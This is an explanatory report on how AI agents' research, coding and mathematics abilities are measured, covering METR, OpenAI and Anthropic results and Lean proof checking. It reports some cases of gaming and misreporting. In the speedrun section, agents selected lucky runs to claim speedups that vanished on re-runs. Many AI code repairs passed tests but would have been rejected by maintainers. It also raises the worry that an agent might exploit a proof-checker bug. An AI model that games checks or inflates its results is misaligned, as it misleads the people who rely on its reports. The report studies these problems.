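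Newsroom America, which summarises coverage in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff considered none of these designs useful. It also reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reach a level METR calls "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both statements can be true if the bar marks a competent proposal and "useful" means that METR would run the evaluation. But the article defines neither term, so it is unclear how far the best models are from designing an evaluation that METR would want.

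The change over a year is encouraging, but it can't be converted into a doubling time. Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

In another of the new tasks, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people, though Newsroom America doesn't give the size of the gap. Any such test needs a standard for judging the scores. If that standard is other people's verdicts, a model can lose marks for a defensible view that differs from theirs. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks, but he thinks a fuller understanding needs much more work.

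GPT-6.2 Astra's top score on TasteVal, a benchmark of "experimental research taste", suggests otherwise. An OpenAI employee took the score as a sign that taste will not hold back AI systems that improve themselves. Mowshowitz thinks TasteVal may measure experimental design more than taste, and that the score may involve leakage, meaning that the model had already seen some of the material. He also relays complaints from users that Astra has worse judgement than the leading Claude models. A high score on a disputed test is weak evidence against users' experience, though their reports are also anecdotal.

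### Code that passes its tests

Software repairs give firmer evidence because a program and a person can both judge the same work. In METR's review of 296 AI-written repairs, maintainers would have rejected about half of those that passed the tests. According to The Decoder, the repairs were for scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three widely used tools for Python programmers. LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, gives the rejection rate as between half and two thirds, depending on the model.

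Maintainers' approval rates were on average 24 percentage points lower than the benchmark's scores, according to daily.dev, a news site for developers. A model that scores 60% on the benchmark might therefore produce repairs that maintainers would accept for only about 36% of the bugs.

The maintainers rejected some repairs because they were badly written, some because they broke other parts of the program, and some because they did not do the main thing they were supposed to do. Of these faults, only bad writing is clearly a matter of judgement. More thorough tests could have caught many of the others, so part of the gap comes from incomplete tests and is weak evidence about whether a program could ever check the work.

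The approval rate may also have risen more slowly than the benchmark scores, though daily.dev notes that METR's evidence for this is weaker. If so, charts based on automatic scores exaggerate how fast models are improving as well as how good they are. An earlier trial by METR (2025) on a small set of real software tasks had a more extreme result, with an agent's code often passing every test but very rarely passing manual review.

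### What a research budget buys

A program can easily check whether a change makes AI training faster, but finding a change worth trying takes judgement. In July 2026, METR (2026) used work of this kind to compare agents with people at equal cost. The *expenditure horizon* is the budget at which an agent and a person make the same progress. The agent makes more progress below that budget, and the person makes more above it.

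METR took its measurements on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Entrants must reach a fixed accuracy at predicting text on eight Nvidia H100 chips, but they can change almost everything else about the training. Between May 2024 and April 2026, 82 successive records cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR (2026) noted in April that such contests let researchers compare AI agents' contributions with human progress over time. The contest also resembles real AI research, although companies train models on a vastly larger scale. The Muon optimiser, a method for adjusting a model during training, began in the speedrun and is now widely used.

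METR first had to estimate the cost of human progress. Two of the most successful contributors estimated that six of their records, which together made training 9.8% faster, had taken them about 140 hours, or roughly 14 hours for each 1%. METR also had a language model estimate the hours from the code and discussion behind the records, which gave 10 hours for each 1%. The model's estimates were too low for the contributors' six records, so METR multiplied its estimates by 1.58. The result is about 16 hours for each 1%, or $2,400 at $150 an hour, which METR rounds to $2,500. This cost hardly changed as the record fell from three minutes to a minute and a half.

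METR thinks this price is probably too low. It leaves out the research papers that inspired some records and the time contributors spent talking over ideas. One of the two contributors estimated that time at about 500 hours over a year, or 28 hours for each of his 18 records. The six records covered in the interviews took an average of 24 hours each, so counting these hours would roughly double the price.

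Each of six models then worked as an agent, starting from the March 2026 record of 85.56 seconds. Each model had 32 H100 chips and up to $10,000 to spend over five days on the chips and running the model. A 1% gain on that record is less than a second, and training times vary from run to run, so METR re-ran every claimed improvement at least 40 times.

GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had seemed to make progress, but they had been selecting lucky runs. Their gains disappeared in the re-runs, and their expenditure horizons are $0. The other four models have horizons from $600 to $3,300. For $10,000, Claude Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 about 1% faster. A person working at METR's estimated rate would have gained about 4% for the same amount.

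Running the agent again would not close that gap. METR compares the agents to apple pickers who can reach only the lower branches. They fill the first basket quickly and cheaply, but a second picker of the same height finds those branches bare. The March record already included improvements made by AI, which probably shortened the horizons somewhat.

The horizon depends heavily on the price of human work. METR recalculated it for the two best models under other assumptions.

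| Cost of a 1% speedup by a person | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

Changing the price tenfold changes Opus 4.8's horizon by a factor of 120. The $14,400 figure also exceeds the agent's budget, so it is presumably based on the assumption that more money would have bought no further progress. The finding that the agents gained 1% to 1.5% and then found little more is much more reliable than any of the dollar amounts.

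METR also asked the contest's maintainer to review what the two best agents had changed. He would have accepted about 70% of the ideas. By his estimate, the acceptable ones accounted for about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and half of GPT-5.5's. His favorite change was GPT-5.5's rewrite of the code that feeds text to the chips, which the model made after timing the steps in its own training logs. He rejected a change that stopped adjusting part of the network once accuracy was very close to the target, because it worked only for that exact target.

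The agents spent most of their effort on small changes to settings. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants, most of them different combinations of a few numbers. The maintainer called this "mostly fiddling with knobs" and thought it would be less useful for training other models. People spent most of their time on ideas that failed, in one case working for about 20 hours before seeing a promising sign. One contributor told METR, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute."

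Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 date from the first half of 2026, and models from that autumn may do better. METR measured agents working alone, so the horizon also does not measure what a person could achieve with an agent's help.

### Training, context or measurement

The weak results on judgement may come from training, if companies have no quick way to score it. Epoch AI's data fit this explanation. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Progress had not accelerated in the same way on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems that models solve without outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that this is because companies have not focused their reinforcement learning on that setup, although there is only about a year of earlier results to compare with.

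But a program can score WeirdML, so if Epoch AI is right about the cause, what a company chooses to train on matters at least as much as whether a program can check it. The speedrun also counts against the simplest version of the training explanation, because the agents could time their own work in minutes and still ran out of good ideas. Timing shows how well an idea worked, but it doesn't help much with choosing the next one. Checkability doesn't predict success very well inside OpenAI either. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models, even though tests can check much of that code.

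Missing context explains some of the failures better. The agents whose repairs the maintainers rejected had one attempt and no feedback, and nobody had told them the project's coding conventions, so METR doesn't treat the result as a basic limit on what models can do. The speedrun agents had all the code but not a year of conversations with other contributors. Still, Epoch AI gave models about as much background as a new employee gets, and no model finished any of the 11 tasks to the required standard.

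The measurements could also be at fault. METR found that agents' results drop substantially when people judge the work as a whole rather than a program scoring it. Some of that drop may come from strict or inconsistent judges, since Lee points out that people at a real workplace might not agree on whether a job was well done. But bad measurement can't explain everything. The maintainers didn't know which repairs were AI-written, and METR used human repairs to correct for the maintainers' strictness. On the speedrun, careful re-runs made the agents look worse.

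Context seems the easiest of the three to test. METR could give the same models a project's history, its old review comments and a maintainer who answers questions, and let them revise their repairs. Maintainers could then review these repairs, mixed with human ones, in another blind review. If they approved about 68% of the AI repairs, as they did of the human ones, the models had mostly been missing information.

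METR's staff could rate evaluation designs by human researchers on the same scale as the models' designs, without knowing who wrote each one. A finding that none of the models' designs were useful would mean much less if the staff also rejected most of the human researchers' designs.

Testing the training explanation would take a company's money. The company could train a model on thousands of expert verdicts about one kind of judgement, such as which of two experiments to run first, and then have it design evaluations, a task it had not practised. If the designs improved, a shortage of scored examples had been holding the model back. If the model got better only at choosing between experiments, it may have learned little more than the experts' tastes.

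## What agents complete inside OpenAI and Google

On the NanoGPT speedrun, agents worked on a problem that METR had set up for measurement. OpenAI has also measured how well agents do whatever its own researchers ask of them, and published the results in September and November 2026. These requests are closer to ordinary work than any benchmark, but nobody outside the company can check the records.

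In October, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agent use a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. At the 90th percentile, the figure was $23,000. The agents ran for 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day, up from 0.5 in May, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad* (2026). OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure.

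### How OpenAI scores the work

OpenAI uses an AI agent, which it calls an agentic classifier, to sort the records of other agents' sessions. The classifier estimates how long the task would have taken a person and puts the session in a band, such as two to four hours. It then looks for evidence of how the task turned out and whether the researcher had to step in.

OpenAI's September analysis left out sessions whose outcome was uncertain. If 100 sessions included 40 clear successes, 40 clear failures and 20 uncertain ones, the published success rate would be 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. It would probably be nearer 40% if the uncertain sessions were mostly judgement tasks, on which agents tend to do worse. OpenAI calls its measurements preliminary.

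### From March to October

According to the November report, the share of two-to-four-hour tasks that agents completed without help rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, it rose from 13% to 35%.

OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate as the models improved, and the September data show such a change. In January, most of the agents' output was research and infrastructure code. By August, technical help and the monitoring of training runs, the tasks agents do best, had grown notably.

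If those two kinds of work grew from 10% to 30% of all tasks, and agents succeeded on 75% of them and 30% of everything else at both dates, the overall success rate would rise from 34.5% to 43.5% without any improvement in the agents. The actual rise on the shorter tasks was 23 points, so a shift of this size would explain nine of those points, or about 40% of the rise.

The differences between kinds of work are larger than the rise since March. The table combines figures from OpenAI, from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and from the Russian technology site iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Some rows cover specific tasks and others cover whole phases of research, so they overlap.

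| Work | Scope | Success without help |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | Task | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | Task | 72% |
| Communicating findings | Phase | 69% |
| Analysing results | Phase | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | Phase | 43% |
| Launching training runs | Task | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | Task | 29% |
| Writing code that runs finished models | Task | 25% |

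Task length may explain some of this, since answering a question about an error message is probably a shorter job than building a new training environment. But researchers' behavior supports the figure for technical questions. OpenAI reports that attendance fell in 2026 at the office hours some teams held for researchers with broken experiments, and one team stopped holding them. Posts in a main internal support channel also fell, and as far as OpenAI knows, the questions did not move to another channel staffed by people.

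### How often people step in

In September OpenAI announced that it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A month later its agents were finishing only about a third of four-to-eight-hour tasks unaided, which is consistent with the announcement because the definition allows for human direction. Over the six months to July, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention.

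If that share still held in October, counting tasks that succeeded with some steering would raise the rate from 35% to over 70%. The share had probably dropped by then, so 70% is likely too high. Still, an agent that needs one correction in an afternoon is far more useful than one that fails, and the headline rates don't distinguish between them.

Intervening takes attention, though, and researchers now divide theirs among many agents. By mid-October, more than two thirds of researchers were running at least four agents at once at peak times, and over a tenth were running at least 16.

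### Who had the ideas

OpenAI also asked its researchers where the main ideas behind recent models came from. For GPT-6 Astra, the pretraining researchers, who work on the stage in which a model learns to predict text, credited every central idea to people, though models had helped carry the ideas out. For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, they described developing some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was their own but only began to work well after Codex suggested a change. For both models, researchers on post-training (the later stage of training) and on safety monitoring named only ideas from people.

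These are a few people's recollections, and someone who developed an idea in a long exchange with an agent may not know who contributed what. But the recollections are consistent with the September usage data, in which high-level planning made up a minimal share of what agents wrote.

Researchers told OpenAI that they are still better than agents at choosing promising directions and at assessing the quality of code, data and scientific writing. TechRadar adds that agents plan experiments poorly, and that seemingly finished work can contain mistakes that take a lot of effort to correct. Infobae reports that some staff called such output "AI slop". One pretraining researcher thought they were better than the agents at sensing which ideas deserve attention, but was not at all sure this would last.

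OpenAI asked 101 of its research staff what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answers were 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. In a smaller survey, 27 of 28 respondents said they would rather work with the newest internal model than with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. These choices were hypothetical, so the answers are better evidence of how much the staff like the agents than of how much work the agents complete.

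An outside experiment supports the complaints about judgement. For *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a group based at Princeton had agents work on the research questions from two unpublished AI papers. The agents got six days and thousands of dollars for computing and model use. The researchers who had written the unpublished papers reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both.

The agents had proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but dropped them after trying them on poor or synthetic data. They gave up their most ambitious targets within the first day and never fundamentally changed course after that. When an AI reviewer pointed out weaknesses, they added caveats to their existing findings. Both runs ended with more than half of the budget for model use unspent. Two papers is a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may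 have preferred their own approach. But the reviewers' preferences can't explain the agents' failure to use the rest of their budget.

### Google's chart

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) assesses how far Google DeepMind has automated its own machine-learning research. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon* lists this assessment among the report's new parts. Google found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, though some components are becoming automated while people remain involved. OpenAI was more positive in September, when it wrote that agents were "meaningfully accelerating research progress", but it expected the overall pace to lag behind measures such as the number of experiments.

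The report includes a chart of success by task length much like OpenAI's, but for a single period, so it can't show a trend.

### Sixteen minutes and nine minutes

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the writer Ramez Naam used both companies' charts to argue that METR's time horizons and the forecasts that rely on them are badly misleading about real work. He puts the 80% time horizon at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google.

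For comparison, he estimates benchmark horizons for the same models. He uses a rule of thumb that, among the models METR has tested, the 80% horizon doubles with every five additional points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. For OpenAI, this gives nearly nine hours, 33 times the internal figure of 16 minutes. For Google, it gives about six hours, 41 times the internal figure of nine minutes.

The two companies' figures are not quite comparable, because Naam raised OpenAI's to allow for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and for faults in the agents' tools but mentions no such adjustment to Google's. The adjustment may explain some of the difference between 16 and nine minutes.

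A rough check using OpenAI's published success rates and the same kind of curve that METR fits puts the task length for 80% success in October at about 16 minutes. The calculation places each band of tasks at its midpoint on a logarithmic scale, which is 2.8 hours for the shorter tasks and 5.7 hours for the longer ones. In October the odds of success were 0.85 to 1 at 2.8 hours and 0.54 to 1 at 5.7 hours, so doubling the length multiplied the odds by 0.63. An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1, and raising the odds from 0.85 to 4 takes about 3.4 halvings of the 2.8-hour length.

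| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4-hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on 4–8-hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| 50% horizon on the curve | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% horizon on the curve | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |
| 80% horizon if the 4–8-hour rate is two points off | 6 to 22 minutes | 9 to 24 minutes |

The exact match with Naam's figure is partly luck, since his includes an allowance and this one doesn't. As the last row shows, the 80% horizon is also very sensitive to small errors, because it is far below the lengths of the tasks used to calculate it. The same two-point error moves the 50% horizon for October much less, only between 2 hours 6 minutes and 2 hours 19 minutes.

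### Is the gap growing?

A fixed gap of 33 times, or about five doublings, would put the workplace only about 20 months behind the benchmark at METR's recent pace of one doubling every four months. Naam grants that exponential growth overcomes such gaps, but his more serious claim is that this one is widening, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend.

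On the rough curve, too, the 80% horizon barely moved between March and October. But the 50% horizon grew by a factor of 2.6 in those seven months, doubling about every five months, which is close to METR's pace. (With errors of two points, the doubling time could be anywhere from three and a half to seven and a half months.) Most of this is visible without fitting a curve. Agents succeeded on 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks in October, compared with 23% of tasks half as long in March, so at that level of reliability the length of task they could handle had more than doubled.

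Naam is right that highly reliable work has lagged, as far as such shaky figures can show, but his phrase "much, much slower" does not describe progress at 50% reliability. The 50% figure is more relevant to a researcher who runs eight agents and keeps the results that work.

### Why the gap is so wide

Much of the gap probably arises because METR times newcomers, while OpenAI's measure counts the hours of researchers who know their own code. Naam cites an estimate that people who know the code can work up to ten times faster, and a tenfold difference would cut 33 to about three and 41 to about four. METR and *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress, had both acknowledged a difference of this kind, but Naam argues that the real one is larger.

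This explanation depends on whose time the classifier estimates, which OpenAI's September report describes only as the time "a human" would take. If the estimates are for a competent outsider, as METR's are, then OpenAI's hours and METR's mean much the same thing and the explanation fails. OpenAI could check this by timing some of its own researchers on a sample of delegated tasks.

Ambiguous or impossible requests explain less of the gap with benchmarks. A benchmark's makers repair or drop tasks that nobody can complete, whereas a researcher in a hurry may ask for something impossible or leave out an essential fact. If 10% of OpenAI's requests were impossible for anyone to complete, the 80% horizon on the rest would be about 26 minutes. At 20%, it would be about 44 minutes, still a twelfth of the nearly nine hours that the benchmarks imply. Naam also found that allowing for such requests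 changed his conclusions little.

Lee points out a related problem, which is that people's goals may change as they work. When a researcher changes their mind halfway through and redirects the agent, the session may count as one that needed help, even though the agent did nothing wrong.

Researchers' choice of which tasks to delegate could raise or lower the rate. Agents would look worse than they are on typical work if researchers keep the easy ten-minute jobs for themselves, or try an agent on a task it will probably fail because a failed attempt does little harm. But researchers also learn what agents can't do and stop asking for it, which makes agents look better. OpenAI's data can't separate these effects, which a benchmark with a fixed set of tasks avoids.

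Classifier errors matter most when success rates are high. If the classifier gets a random 10% of verdicts wrong, an agent that succeeds 80% of the time will appear to succeed 74% of the time. Correcting for this error rate would raise the October figure from 16 minutes to about 26. Errors in the estimated human times would also shorten the apparent horizon, because some longer tasks would be counted as short ones.

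However, errors may not be random, and the Center for AI Safety's judge of freelance projects erred heavily on the lenient side. OpenAI's classifier should be more reliable because it checks for evidence of the outcome rather than just giving an opinion of the work, but if it is at all lenient, the true gap is wider than Naam says.

A tenfold difference in speed and a classifier that errs one time in ten would together shrink the gap at OpenAI from 33 to about two. This calculation is generous because it uses the upper end of the speed estimate. Still, it suggests that METR's chart and OpenAI's records can both be roughly right, as long as a nine-hour benchmark horizon isn't taken to mean nine hours of an OpenAI researcher's work.

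Short horizons also don't rule out faster research. In an investigation of Anthropic that Zvi Mowshowitz discusses in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that progress there was roughly twice as fast as it had been before October 2025, and attributed most of the increase to AI. Naam's figures count what agents finish alone, and a researcher who steps in once or twice an afternoon can get much more out of them.

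## Mathematics: results no person had reached

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, on problems that no mathematician had solved. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, they form 372 families, each made up of a main result and any companion arguments, consequences or alternative proofs. OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, so it made progress on about 9% of them. At the time, OpenAI's agents were still failing more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks its researchers gave them.

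Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that 63% of the 372 are full solutions and another 27% settle special cases. That means about 234 problems, or 6%, were fully solved. The true rate may be higher because, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI published only what it judged significant enough.

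OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every manuscript came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the computing for an average result at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the cost of that computing at $100 to $1,000.

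One of the manuscripts settles Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions by proving that no algorithm can decide, for every equation built from whole numbers, unknowns, additions and multiplications, whether it has a solution in fractions. The proof is 62 pages long and depends on two other new results from the same release, so a mistake in either would invalidate the proof.

A mistake did spread in this way elsewhere. On 7 October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts over a sign error, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. The error broke an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two had taken from it. OpenAI also revised 14 others. The 17 manuscripts are a small share of the 722 (2.4%), but these are only the faults that OpenAI found within about a day.

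Finding the rest by reading would take a long time. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard went through 30 manuscripts close to his specialty and found seven relevant, only one of which came with a computer-checked proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI garbage and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

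### What a proof checker does

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs as code. A small program at its centre, the *kernel*, checks that each step follows from earlier steps and a few basic axioms. It doesn't use a language model or estimate whether an argument looks plausible.

Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, gives as a small example the theorem that the square of an odd number is odd. A number n is odd if n = 2k + 1 for some whole number k. To prove that n² is odd, the author has to supply a whole number m with n² = 2m + 1. Since (2k + 1)² = 4k² + 4k + 1, the number m = 2k² + 2k works, and the kernel accepts it. If the author supplies 2k² + k instead, the two sides don't match and the kernel rejects the proof. It would reject a proof with a sign error like the one in OpenAI's three papers for the same reason.

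A reader therefore doesn't need to know whether the author is careful, honest or even human. Eminent mathematicians also use Lean to check their own work. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes how Peter Scholze asked Lean users in 2021 to check a complicated new proof of his. In the October release, 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof.

Someone still has to check that the theorem stated in the Lean file is the one people care about. In September, OpenAI released a solution of a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid motion, with a Lean proof. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge then showed that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI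 says its models may have found two different proofs. A more serious complaint concerns Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* argues that OpenAI proved a weak form of existence that the official statement of the prize problem explicitly excludes. Lean can't settle this kind of dispute, because the two sides disagree about what the theorem amounts to, not whether the proof is valid.

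The checker can also have bugs. In September the security firm Trail of Bits showed Lean accepting a bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that was a few lines long (*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, 2026). Lean's developers have fixed that bug. Breitner's *Riemann con leche* (2026) describes a short spike in such discoveries that year, because AI models had become very good at finding bugs. People worried that an agent might exploit a bug instead of proving the theorem, though Breitner has not seen one do so unasked. The usual precaution is to run the same proof through several checkers written by different programmers, since they are unlikely to share a mistake. Breitner also wrote a checker, con-leche, that comes with a proof that it cannot accept a false theorem.

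### Four results

**Unit distances (May).** In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Evenly spaced points on a line give n − 1 pairs, and a suitable grid gives more. Erdős conjectured that even the best arrangement gives only slightly more than n. An internal model at OpenAI (2026) disproved this by showing that some arrangements have more such pairs than he thought possible. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder. One of them, Tim Gowers, called it a milestone in Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026). The mathematician Melanie Wood noticed very similar ideas in earlier papers that the model had not credited. She said in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* that a person who knew of those papers and didn't credit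 them would be guilty of malpractice.

**The Jacobian conjecture (July).** The conjecture concerns functions that turn three numbers into three others using only addition and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant of such a function measures how much it stretches space around each point. The conjecture was that if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another function can always undo the first. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's model Fable to find a three-dimensional function that meets the condition but sends several points to the same place, as Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* explains. No function can undo this one, because the shared result could have come from any of those points. Checking the example takes a page of algebra and doesn't need Lean. The mathematician Terence Tao noted that a brute-force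 search would have been very unlikely to find it.

**The Riemann hypothesis (November).** Prime numbers become rarer at a predictable rate, and the hypothesis, from 1859, limits how far the prediction can be off. There are about 1.8 × 10²² primes below 10²⁴. One result in the October release limited the error to roughly x^(7/8) for primes below x, or about 10²¹ when x is 10²⁴. The full hypothesis limits it to about 10¹², ignoring smaller factors. Claude tried and failed to prove the hypothesis in August but improved a related bound, according to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026). Alpöge then worked on the hypothesis with Claude for about six weeks.

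Alpöge started from a 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. That proof used a calculus technique that does not work for whole numbers. He replaced the technique with a chain of transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. He wrote that near the end Claude "far outpaced me", and admitted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had contributed.

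He published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, and within a day dozens of people had compiled it. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) confirms that it proves exactly the statement of the hypothesis already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, and that several independent checkers accept it. The mathematician Daniel Litt said that no human understood it yet, according to ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has since written a provisional 265-page guide with help from three companies' models, according to Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026). Anthropic has also used Claude to cut the proof to 76,000 lines, according to Zvi Mowshowitz.

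**Exotic spheres (December).** Topologists had long asked whether a space can match the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly. In six papers dated 4 December, an internal OpenAI model constructed such spaces, disproving the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, as GeekRadar reported. The main result has a Lean proof, but topologists still have to understand the construction.

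In theoretical computer science, people have already done that kind of work on a smaller result. A minimum spanning tree is the cheapest set of links that connects every point in a network, such as the least cable needed to join every house in a village. An algorithm has to look at each possible link at least once, so its running time must be at least proportional to the number of links. In November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a method that runs in time proportional to the number of links without relying on random choices, which had been an open problem for decades. They wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", specifically GPT-6.2 Astra, and described their own part as verifying, simplifying and clarifying. Other people could read the resulting algorithm, unlike the 17 million lines of the first Riemann proof.

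### Why the same models fail ordinary projects

Fable found the Jacobian counterexample in July, at about the time that Fable 5 completed only 16% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. Part of the contrast comes from the different human baselines. Freelancers had already finished every project in the index, so the human score is 100% by design. Nobody had solved the mathematics problems, so a model that solves 9% of them beats the human score of zero, even though it fails more often than Fable 5 did on the freelance projects.

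The most common explanation for the models' success in mathematics is that answers are easy to check. This explains much about how companies train the models, but less about how the models found these particular results. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes ten earlier results that OpenAI released in August. The model found the arguments, people prepared the manuscripts with its help, and the model wrote the Lean proofs afterwards. People checked the unit distance proof. So a model can do original mathematics without a program marking each attempt, though it may have needed years of such marking in training first.

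Massive parallel effort doesn't seem to be essential either. OpenAI reportedly used 10,000 AI systems and $15 million on Navier–Stokes, but most of the October results took one agent about three hours. OpenAI did work on many problems in parallel, so it could try 4,000 and publish the ones that worked. A client who has ordered an advertisement gains nothing if the agent succeeds at somebody else's kitchen plan.

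A third explanation is that mathematical problems are self-contained. The unit distance problem can be stated in one sentence, and most of the background is in published papers and books. This explains the contrast with Epoch AI's own tasks well, but does little to explain the contrast with the freelance projects, because those also come with a complete brief.

The freelance failures have more to do with the form of the product, since a proof is text and most freelance projects need pictures, sound or 3D models. A proof also counts even if it is ugly, as the Riemann proof did despite being enormous and containing unnecessary material, but a jeweller would reject a correct ring with clumsy prongs.

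When mathematics calls for taste, models show weaknesses similar to those they show elsewhere. The October papers vary widely in readability, and a specialist could not follow the one on a favourite problem of his. In Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, Litt says the models solved "maybe eight" problems in the first round of First Proof, a test on research problems, but also produced thousands of pages of garbage. The evidence on choosing problems is less clear. Several mathematicians suspect that the model came up with some of the October questions itself, because they are so specific or go against what experts believed. OpenAI did not answer when Scientific American asked about this. If the mathematicians are right, the model has some taste in problems, though OpenAI still chose what to publish.

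### What a 9% success rate is worth

A model with a low success rate is useful if failures cost little and someone can tell them from successes. At 372 successes in 4,000 attempts, the model needs about 11 attempts for each result. If every attempt costs $1,000, the top of Leech and colleagues' range, and a Lean proof shows which attempts succeeded, a result costs about $10,800. If there were no proof checker and an expert had to spend two weeks on each attempt, at $8,000 per attempt, a result would cost about $97,000, most of it spent on reading wrong proofs. The real cost lies somewhere between, since more than half of the October results had no full Lean proof, and translating an argument into Lean also costs something. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that finding the Navier–Stokes solution took 88 hours, and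 translating it into Lean and checking it took another 17.

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wants OpenAI to also publish the thousands of problems that the model failed to solve. The list would help others estimate their chances of success before they pay for an attempt. The failures did little harm, though, because the unsolved problems are as open as before.

Payroll needs a much higher success rate. Suppose a company has 200 employees, and a clerk needs ten minutes to work out a payslip and six to check one. Alone, the clerk finishes in about 33 hours. With a model that gets 9% of payslips right, the clerk spends 20 hours checking all 200 and about 30 more redoing the 182 that are wrong, so the job takes 17 hours longer. Under the rule for GDPval's drafts, the break-even success rate is checking time divided by working time, so the model saves time only if it gets more than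 60% of payslips right. A problem that people have failed to solve for 80 years would take a person so long that almost any success rate is enough.

The company also can't pay only the 18 employees whose payslips are right and leave the rest unresolved. Even a model that got 99% of payslips right would get two of the 200 wrong every month, and an unchecked mistake could leave someone unable to pay the rent.

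Researchers in France have used formal checking to catch bugs in software that calculates family benefits (Mehta, *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*). A company could likewise have a model write its payroll program once, along with a proof that the program follows the tax rules, and then run that program every month. The proof would not show that employees' hours were entered correctly.

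## Measures of pace: capability indices, training loss and computing power

Extending METR's time horizon means timing people on longer and longer tasks, so forecasters also follow three measures that don't require timing people: an index that combines many benchmarks, the errors a model makes when it predicts text, and the computing power that companies use for training.

### One score from many benchmarks

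The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) draws on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI, so it can show progress long after any one of them has saturated. The method, item response theory, comes from educational testing, where examiners use it to compare students who sat different exams. The formula for the score of model m on benchmark b is

score(m, b) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

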